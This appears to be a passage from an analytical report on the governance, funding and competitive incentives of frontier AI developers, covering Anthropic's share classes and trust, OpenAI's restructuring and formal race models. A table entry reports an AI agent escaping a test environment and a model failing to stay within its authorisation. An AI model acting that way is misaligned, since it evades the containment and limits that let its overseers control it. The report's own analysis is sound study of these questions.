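2. Who can remove or override it?
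3. Has anyone used it to stop something profitable?
4. What do the people who hold the power gain if the company grows?

Suppose Tern has an outside safety panel that can hold back any model for six months. Tern's founders own 50 million of its 120 million shares, investors own 50 million and staff own 20 million. If a simple majority of shares can abolish the panel, investors and staff can do so over the founders' objections. If abolition takes two-thirds, or 80 million votes, nobody can do it without the founders. If shareholders can hold a vote within 30 days, a majority large enough to abolish the panel can also cut a six-month delay to 30 days.

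### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit (Anthropic, *Form S-1*, 2026).

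Delaware law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors meet the duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. Since 2020, owning the company's shares has not counted as a conflict by itself. A director with billions of dollars in shares can therefore lawfully decide that a risky launch balances the interests appropriately.

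Only shareholders, not customers or the public, can sue to enforce the duty. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's May valuation, 2% would have cost about $19 billion. Now that the company is listed, a shareholder can qualify with about 16,000 shares at the 4 December price. That shareholder would still have to show that no sensible director could have approved the decision, and most shareholders have little reason to try. When Anthropic explained why it had created a separate trust, it said that PBC status allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public.

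Benefit corporation status is also fairly easy to drop. Delaware once required approval from two-thirds of the shares, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough once the board agrees, unless the company's charter requires more. xAI began as a benefit corporation under Nevada law and had given up that status by May 2024.

No Delaware court seems to have made a PBC give up profit. The PBC duty helps directors mainly as a defence if shareholders sue them over a delay, and directors of ordinary companies already have wide discretion over such decisions. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. That warning probably protects a cautious board about as much as the duty does.

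### Who can say no at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate votes from money:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes | – |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes | Becomes Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer |
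| F | One share, held by the seven founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No | After most founders leave |
| E | Staff other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No | With Class F |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No | No end date |

After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google held 13.4%, excluding the shares the banks had an option to buy (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Both companies have a large interest in Anthropic's growth but no vote on its directors. The suppliers that bought $26 billion of stock alongside the listing also received Class N shares.

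The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. They choose four of the seven directors and can replace directors whose decisions they dislike. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive or cancel a launch themselves, but the four directors they choose can outvote the other three on either question.

That majority is narrow, and one of its four seats needs approval beyond the trustees' own vote. The business ethics scholar Ewan Kingston noted that the trust's appointees first became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive, Dario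 Amodei, break ties, so for more than four months he would have decided any vote that split along those lines.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors. They must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Anthropic can put her there because Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling holder from the rule that such committees be independent.

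The current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. thezvi sees the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees would probably have to rely on Anthropic's staff, or hire experts, to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release.

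The directors they choose do have money at stake. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings had 9,410 Anthropic shares through stock awards, worth about $1.2 million at the 4 December price, and Chris Liddell bought shares at the listing. Both holdings are tiny compared with the founders' and may matter little to people who are already rich.

### How insiders can overrule the trust

Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who designed the trust described this power as a failsafe for shareholders. The required majority grew over time because the designers expected Anthropic to need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. In June 2026, Fortune described a paper that rated Anthropic's design above OpenAI's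 but described this power as a kill switch.

Outsiders could not check how shareholders could override Anthropic's trust. The charter that Anthropic adopted in September contained no override mechanism, so loops concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The listing appears to have moved this power from investors to insiders. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

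This reduces investors' influence, because Amazon could not vote to abolish a trust that was holding back a profitable model. But if the trustees wanted a delay and the founders wanted to launch, employees who have pledged shares could settle the matter, and those who have pledged most would have the most votes. They would no longer profit personally from the pledged shares, but many have other shares that would lose value in a delay, and the charities they support would get less if the price fell.

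If this dispute ever happened, a regulator should look at who campaigned for employees' votes, whether a share sale was due, and who the rules allowed to sell shares after leaving the company.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven founders hold their single Class F share through Founder LLC. Each has one vote on how to use it, so Dario Amodei cannot control the share alone, whereas Elon Musk holds most of the power at SpaceX. Any four founders can usually direct 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out, but some decisions require a larger majority of the founders.

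Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most founders cannot agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A deadlock would therefore give ordinary shareholders real influence. The founders would still keep some influence, because they own more than a fifth of the Class A shares. Those shares give each founder another 1.6% of the general vote, bringing the group's total to about 61%.

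The arrangement lasts until Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 consecutive days. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explained that a 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. Class A holders would control the general vote only after five of the seven founders had left and about 18 months had passed.

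Even then, investors could not take over quickly. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, and the trust could still elect four of them. The trust might even be in a stronger position, because the founders' and staff's special votes would be gone. Its power to restrain Anthropic today may therefore differ from its power after the founders leave.

A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help direct the controlling vote. At $126 a share, each founder's remaining stake is worth about $30 billion, and each has pledged to give away 80% of it:

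| Founder's position | Shares kept | Value | Cost to the founder of a 10% price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 237m | $29.9bn | $3.0bn |
| After giving away 80% | 47m | $6.0bn | $600m |
| After giving away 98% | 4.7m | $600m | $60m |

If all seven founders gave away 98% of their shares, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still control its general vote. Critics of such structures usually object that controllers with so little money at stake will make careless decisions. But smaller stakes could help safety, because founders who own less have less to lose from a delay. Without the rule, a founder would have to choose between giving away shares and keeping influence.

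Charitable giving does not remove the interest in growth, though. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $107 billion at the same price. A 10% fall in the share price would cost it almost $11 billion. A founder who expects that money to pay for medical research or safety work might have unselfish reasons to resist a delay.

There is no public evidence that the trustees have overruled Anthropic's managers or that they asked for the six-week training delay Amodei announced in November. The delay is therefore some evidence that the founders will make sacrifices for safety, but it doesn't show what would happen if they refused to.

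### OpenAI's profit cap and the rules that replaced it

In 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit set up a company to raise money from investors and capped their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

A cap on investor returns reduces pressure for growth only when investors expect their returns to come near it. An investor hoping to triple their money gains just as much from a faster launch under a cap of 100 times the investment as with no cap. OpenAI's cap would have had more effect if the company had become extremely profitable, because investors would have gained nothing from profits above the limit.

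OpenAI removed its cap on investor returns in October 2025, partly to secure SoftBank's conditional $20 billion. The company was still losing money, so the cap had probably never directed any profit to the nonprofit. The cap was weak because OpenAI kept needing money from the investors whose returns it limited.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new company and can remove them. It received about 26% of the shares in the restructuring, and will receive more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If it has neither bought nor sold shares since, later funding has reduced its stake to roughly 22%, worth about $275 billion at the November valuation. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the stake's value would fall by more than $27 billion. The Foundation can use its wealth for the public good, but it has a strong financial reason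 to want OpenAI to grow.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have opposed the restructuring in court but agreed not to after OpenAI accepted several conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, whereas an ordinary PBC's directors must also weigh shareholders' returns. The Foundation also kept a safety and security committee that can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

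Formally, this committee has a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees, who must work through directors. Its independence is less clear, because when the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Most of the people who could stop a launch also shared responsibility for the company's growth. OpenAI has not announced any release that the committee blocked, although the committee could have delayed one privately.

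The two states can enforce their conditions but could also agree to change them. A critic quoted by Fortune said that if OpenAI's structure hurt its share price in a stock market listing, it would not be surprising for the company to ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, so anyone assessing these protections should compare the terms in its prospectus with the 2025 conditions.

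Private donors have had less success enforcing OpenAI's founding promises. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued over its turn towards profit, alleging that its leaders had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly. In May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims.

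The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but that the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk owns a rival developer, so the case was an imperfect test of whether a disinterested donor could succeed. The case does show that a donor who relies on a founding promise must sue before the legal deadline.

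In 2023, OpenAI's directors had much stronger formal powers than a donor has and no duty to increase profits. They dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review blamed the dismissal on a breakdown in trust, so the directors were not simply trying to stop a profitable product. But the episode shows that directors can hold every legal power they need and still have a decision reversed if the people who fund and run the company refuse to cooperate.

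TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported that after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Anthropic's investors and customers asked the company's top lawyer, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Israel told them it couldn't. His answer reassured investors, but a regulator might be less pleased, because a board that can never remove a chief executive against investors' wishes offers the public little protection.

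### Developers that rely on a promise or an owner

Safe Superintelligence, which has no sales, took a simpler approach. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024. They said they planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people.

Such a promise removes some pressure at the start, because the company has no quarterly targets or product deadlines to miss and no customers to lose. But the promise is a business plan, so the founders can change it more easily than Anthropic can change its share classes. Investors in the founders' company also still expect its value to grow.

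Safe Superintelligence has no revenue, so it must raise money to pay for its research. If a rival released a much better model, its next investors might ask for an earlier product or a lower share price. Planning to sell only one product could also lead managers to rush it, since nothing else would bring in money. To judge how well the promise protects safety work, an outsider would need to know how many months of cash the laboratory has and who has the power to replace Sutskever.

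Google DeepMind can rely on Alphabet's income while it delays a release. It has no outside shareholders pressing it to launch, but it also has no separate owners or trustees who could refuse an order from Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of its votes. If they and Alphabet's managers wanted a model released, the laboratory's leaders could object or resign but could not outvote them.

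Mark Zuckerberg alone has the same power at Meta, and Elon Musk has it at xAI through SpaceX. Both developers can ignore impatient shareholders, but how each uses that freedom depends almost entirely on one person's judgment.

### Whether founder control protects safety

Founders who cannot lose a shareholder vote can accept lower profits without losing their jobs. Anthropic told investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Without the special share, the founders' stock would give them only about a fifth of the votes after an initial public offering.

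Investors seem willing to accept such terms. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, according to data that Lichtenberg cites from Jay Ritter of the University of Florida. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years after listing, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control improves results, because companies with strong prospects may find it easier to sell shares with few votes. The figures also measure only investors' returns, and a company can reward its shareholders while harming other people.

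Anthropic sold its shares above its initial price range, although Axios had suggested before the listing that the company's public purpose might make some investors pay less. Investors may value careful management, and they may also expect the founders and trustees to use their powers rarely. If they do expect that, the high price is a reason to doubt that the rules will ever cost investors much.

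The case against founder control is that shareholders sometimes ask for more safety, and founders can block them. Activist investors raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, but the company resisted, and they could not win without Zuckerberg's votes. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Anthropic's founders could just as easily defeat a shareholder proposal for an outside audit of its safety work.

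Founders also have their own reasons to want growth. Protecting founders from shareholders helps only when the founders want something different, and the Anthropic founders' own stakes give them much the same interest in a high share price. Their pledges and the November delay suggest that they may accept losses on those stakes, but outsiders have no vote that could force them to.

Anthropic's founders can slow down without fear of losing their jobs in a shareholder vote, but they may not do so alone. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but wants most limits on the pace of development to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own research. Voting rules can't remove that pressure because it comes from other developers.

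## Judging the effect on competition between developers

Even founders who can ignore their shareholders have to respond when a rival raises billions of dollars and spends it on a better model. Investors fund much of this competition, so a financing deal can change the choices of developers that took no part in it.

### How one raise reaches the others

Suppose Tern's competitor Gannet raises $3 billion in a primary round. Tern has $1.3 billion in cash, 120 million shares worth $40 each and $500 million of yearly sales.

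Gannet first reserves chips and data centres for the next three years. Suppliers have less left to sell, so Tern has to order earlier or pay more. Gannet then offers 100 of Tern's researchers better pay. If keeping them takes an extra $3 million in shares each, Tern issues 7.5 million new shares, and everyone else's stake shrinks by about 6%. Gannet can also afford to halve its prices for a year. If Tern matches the cut and its customers buy no more than before, Tern loses $250 million, about a fifth of its cash.

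Anthropic's money reaches a competitor more directly. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, which owns xAI, and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $37 billion a year, which SpaceX could spend on xAI's models.

Rivals affect when a developer releases models because they affect its sales. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases comes with being at the frontier. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter mainly to a period when its models were weaker relative to its rivals'. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models on 22 September. Money helps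 a developer respond quickly to a rival's launch, but matching release dates don't show that a particular funding round sped up a release.

A large raise can also leave fewer developers competing. Character.AI, a chatbot company, stopped building its own models around the time OpenAI announced its $6.6 billion round in October 2024. Fortune (2024) interpreted the timing as a sign of which companies could still afford to compete.

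### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models how much care teams would take when competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

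The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose Tern's capability is 1.5, Gannet's is 1.3, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know all this. If Tern chooses safety of 0.6, its score is 0.9. Gannet can beat that by choosing safety just below 0.4, for an expected value of almost 0.4. Letting Tern win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to Gannet, so Gannet cuts its precautions and Tern has to respond.

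Tern is secure only once it lowers its safety to 0.4. Gannet would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which would be worth less to it than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by letting Tern win. Tern therefore wins with 40% of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Adding teams can also reduce safety. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *μ* and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses safety of *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), again up to 1. With *μ* = 2 and enmity of 0.5, two teams take full precautions. Five teams choose 0.8, for a 20% chance of disaster, and ten choose 0.4, for a 60% chance.

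Teams take the most care when they know the least about each other. A stock market listing that reveals a developer's spending to its rivals might therefore make a race more dangerous, although rivals can already judge its progress from the models it sells.

### Adding money to the model

Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on that model, describes capability as depending on a team's talent, money and other resources. The table below extends that idea beyond either paper. It is only an illustration and assumes that each $1 billion adds 0.1 to a team's capability.

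| Who raises money | Tern's capability | Gannet's capability | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both raise $3bn | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Only Tern raises $3bn | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Only Gannet raises $2bn | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Only Gannet raises $5bn | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |

If both teams raise equal sums, the race stays as tight as before, and both have new investors to repay. A large sum for the leader lets it take full precautions, while a moderate sum for the team behind can lead to a tie, the most dangerous result in the table. The size of a raise is therefore little help in judging its effect without knowing whether it widens or narrows the gap.

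The big developers' finances in 2026 most resemble the row in which both developers raise money. OpenAI announced about $133 billion in funding, Anthropic completed $95 billion of private rounds and then an $81.3 billion listing, and Alphabet generated $174 billion from its operations in a year. The gaps between their models have stayed small. Dario Amodei wrote in his November essay that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

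The reassuring result in the row where only Tern raises money depends on Gannet giving up rather than taking more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind leads players to take more risks. A trailing laboratory whose investors are losing patience might do the same, even when it has little chance of winning. The extension also assumes that money buys only speed. If Tern spent part of its $3 billion on tests that give the same protection in less time, it could be safer without a larger lead.

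How investors divide money among AI developers may affect competition as much as the total they invest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more competitors shifts spending towards speed. If that holds for AI, more of a $100 billion investment would go towards speed if it were split among five laboratories than between two.

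### Funding that rivals can spoil

An investor who funds a company only if it does well gives its managers a reason to work hard. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, pointed out that this also gives competitors a reason to make the company do badly.

Suppose an investor will pay Tern $600 million next year if its sales reach $500 million, and Tern cannot survive without the money. Gannet cuts its prices, which costs it $200 million. Tern's sales reach only $400 million, the investor doesn't pay, and Tern closes. If Tern's former customers then bring Gannet an extra $100 million of profit a year, Gannet recovers the $200 million in two years. Had the investor promised the $600 million regardless of sales, Gannet would have lost $200 million without forcing Tern to close, but Tern's managers would have had less reason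 to control costs. In Bolton and Scharfstein's analysis, the best contract reduces both the risk from a rival's price cuts and the weakness in cost control, but eliminates neither.

Tern could also miss the target by holding a model back for safety tests. Gannet would then gain as much as it would from a price war, without having to cut its prices. A developer whose funding depends on sales therefore has to consider how its rivals, as well as its investors, will respond to a delay.

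This threat to Anthropic is now small, because little of its funding still depends on sales targets and most competitors can't see them. Google can see them, and it sells rival models. OpenAI is more exposed, because Amazon's $35 billion depends partly on OpenAI listing its shares, and a strong launch by a rival could make those shares harder to sell.

No one has shown that an AI developer cut prices or timed a launch to deprive a competitor of funding, and ordinary competition would look much the same to outsiders. Stronger evidence would be a developer keeping its price below the cost of serving customers until a rival's funding deadline, then raising it soon afterwards.

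### Investors who back one side or several

OpenAI tried to affect its rivals' funding more directly. During its 2024 round, it asked investors not to back Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, and two companies that sell AI search tools, Perplexity and Glean, according to Reuters' *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (2024). The request was not legally binding, as The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024) noted. An investor who ignored it might still have worried about getting a place in OpenAI's next round.

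The request doesn't seem to have left any of the named companies short of money. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion five months later and $13 billion that September. Microsoft and Nvidia were both in the 2024 round, according to S&P Global (2024), and both have since agreed to invest in Anthropic. Perhaps the named companies lost some smaller investors because of the request, but nobody outside those talks could count them.

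Many investors prefer to hold stakes in several developers. *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals* (Mascarenhas) compares the approach to buying an index fund and reports that the venture capital firm Sequoia joined a $6 billion funding round for xAI. *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* (Clark) describes such investments as a hedge. Amazon now has large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

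An owner of two rivals could, in theory, want them to compete less fiercely. Suppose Tern would gain $500 million in value by skipping the last month of tests, $400 million of it at Gannet's expense. Launching early also carries a 2% chance of an accident that would cost each company $5 billion, an expected loss of $100 million each.

| Fund's holding | Gain from Tern | Loss from Gannet's lost business | Expected loss from an accident | Result |
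|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of Tern | $25m | none | $5m | $20m gain |
| 5% of Tern and 5% of Gannet | $25m | $20m | $10m | $5m loss |

The second fund would prefer that Tern finish its tests, but it can act on that preference only if Tern's managers listen, and most investors in AI developers have few or no votes.

Investors with stakes across the industry may also dislike industry-wide caution. The Nasdaq-100 lost more than $600 billion over two days after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, because traders feared that developers would buy fewer chips, Hindustan Times reported. Prices recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less. An investor with shares in Nvidia, Amazon and both laboratories has little stake in which laboratory wins but a large stake in how much they all spend. Shared ownership might therefore weaken competition for customers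 without slowing the growth in computing.

### Whether competition has weakened safety practice

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates three reasons developers race. They discount future losses, they don't bear all the harm from a disaster, and they compete with each other. Fundraising can make developers discount future losses more by bringing in investors who want quick returns, and it can intensify competition by funding better-equipped rivals. If a developer relaxes a safety rule when it is short of cash, its need for money is a likely cause, but rivalry is the better explanation if it has plenty of cash and a strong competitor.

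The clearest case of a weakened promise is Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets the safeguards the company needs as its models become more powerful. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause if those safeguards were not ready, according to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. It replaced the commitment with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and some outside review, and turned certain safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The newsletter Memorandum described a new "dual condition" under which Anthropic would consider a pause only if it was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was material.

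Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month, so the timing fits rivalry better than a need for cash as the reason for his position. But OpenAI was about to announce its $122 billion round, so investors were also funding the competitors Kaplan had in mind.

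The race model gives some support to Kaplan's reasoning. Only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster in the model, so a trailing team that pauses has no direct effect. But the leader is careless only because the other team might undercut it. If Gannet could bind itself never to go below safety of 0.7, Tern could win with safety of almost 0.9 instead of 0.4, and both teams would be better off. A trailing developer's promise can therefore make the leader safer, provided the leader believes it and it is hard to withdraw. Anthropic's old commitment did not meet the second condition, because Anthropic could drop it alone.

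Other decisions in 2026 went towards caution:

| Date | Developer | Decision | Reason given | Finances at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Dropped its commitment to pause | Competitors were moving ahead | Raised $30bn that month |
| February to June | Anthropic | Kept its Mythos model from general release | Too dangerous for the public | Raised $65bn in May |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent escaped a test environment; Astra did too poorly at staying within its authorisation | Ruled out a 2026 listing |
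| November | Anthropic | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Security and alignment | Listed in an $81.3bn share offering |

Amodei later said that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of its lead, as Tech Trenches reported. Investors still paid about 2.4 times the February price in May, while the model was off the market. Rapid revenue growth explains much of that price, but the round shows that investors will fund a developer that is visibly withholding its best product. The companies had access to plenty of money when they made all four decisions, so cash alone cannot explain why one was less cautious than the others.

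Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because it does not have to persuade outside investors before each new model. Google still released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If parent-funded laboratories release models about as fast as the others, then not having to raise money does not remove the pressure to race. The comparison is imperfect because Alphabet's shareholders also want returns on its AI spending.

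None of this shows whether models now get less testing before release. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, CBS News reported, but that warning doesn't show that this has happened. The number of days each developer spent testing each successive model would be much better evidence, especially if it fell after a rival's launch but not before the developer's own fundraising.

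Competition can also spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says other companies then take more interest in it. Competition helped spread one practice this year, when OpenAI followed Anthropic in agreeing to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But thezvi found that neither has given the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect from competitors.

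### Attempts to slow down together

Each developer may prefer a slower race and still refuse to slow down first. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* show how strong that reluctance can be. Two developers who always choose safety expect 59 points each. A developer who cuts safety while the other stays careful expects 121.6 points if there is no disaster, so cutting safety is the better choice unless the chance of disaster is above about 52%. If both cut safety, each expects 68 points if there is no disaster, while a developer who stays careful alone gets 5.4, so staying careful alone is better only if the chance of disaster is above 92%.

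In June 2026, three days after it confidentially filed for its listing, Anthropic published a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. Anthropic would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Altman said OpenAI had helped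 shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employers can comfortably support this request because it would not restrict them until their rivals were restricted too.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators but left the slowdown itself to agreements among companies and then among governments. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, which is partly why Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging". The plan would need an antitrust exemption from the US government, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was more hopeful about acting without one. In a passage quoted in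 Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), he wrote that voluntary slowdowns should become common until laboratories share a safety standard.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to make the slowing compulsory. His most specific proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may be used to help build its successor. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work. The difference is a rough measure of how much Anthropic thinks it can slow down while its rivals remain free to go faster, although Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment. On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI should become, but did not specify a threshold, a timetable or a body to enforce them.

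Finance affects whether a joint slowdown can last. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms can both pause while their models are not too far ahead of what safety methods can handle, but beyond that point they race. Faster safety progress and a lower discount rate make pausing more likely. The discount rate is how much less a gain or loss counts for each year it is delayed. At 10% a year, a $100 billion loss in ten years counts as about $39 billion now. At 25%, about the annual return an investor needs to triple their money in five years, it counts as about $11 billion. Managers who adopt their investors' high discount rates will give less weight to a distant disaster and find racing more attractive.

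The timing of Amodei's proposals has drawn suspicion because the first came two months before Anthropic's listing and the second eleven days after it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom but objected to letting the company that was winning and preparing to sell shares decide the pace. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told the Associated Press that the large laboratories were building "a wall or a moat" against smaller ones. In the race model, an agreement that stops both teams where they stand preserves the leader's advantage.

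Those motives may be real, but technology shares fell immediately after the September essay, so it was a poor way to raise a listing price in the short term. Amodei's proposals also drew criticism for asking too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, whose developers trail by much less time than that.

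The moat argument is easier to test against the terms of a proposed law than against Amodei's motives. Suppose the law makes Tern and Gannet each wait 90 days, and each burns $100 million a month. Gannet has $6 billion, so the wait uses 5% of its cash, but if Tern has $600 million left, the wait uses half. Tern might have to raise money during the wait, with no new model to show investors, and would then accept worse terms or sell itself to Gannet. A regulator could reduce that risk by letting Tern keep selling its existing models and by announcing the length of the wait in advance, so that Tern's investors could plan for it. Exempting small laboratories would help them more, but it would also encourage investors to move their money to the exempt laboratories.

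## Tracing how much money reaches safety work

A compulsory 90-day wait would help most if developers used it to make their models safer, which takes staff and computing power. Investors' money can pay for both, but managers decide how much goes to safety, and outsiders rarely learn the amount.

### What Anthropic's 6% covers

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a rare account of how a developer divides its computing power. About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The week ran from 13 to 20 July, and safety work included alignment (making a model behave as people intend), interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone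 tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The share was 12% for research directed by AI agents.

Together, the two percentages imply that agents directed at most half of the research computing. If they directed a quarter, only 4% of the remaining computing went to safety.

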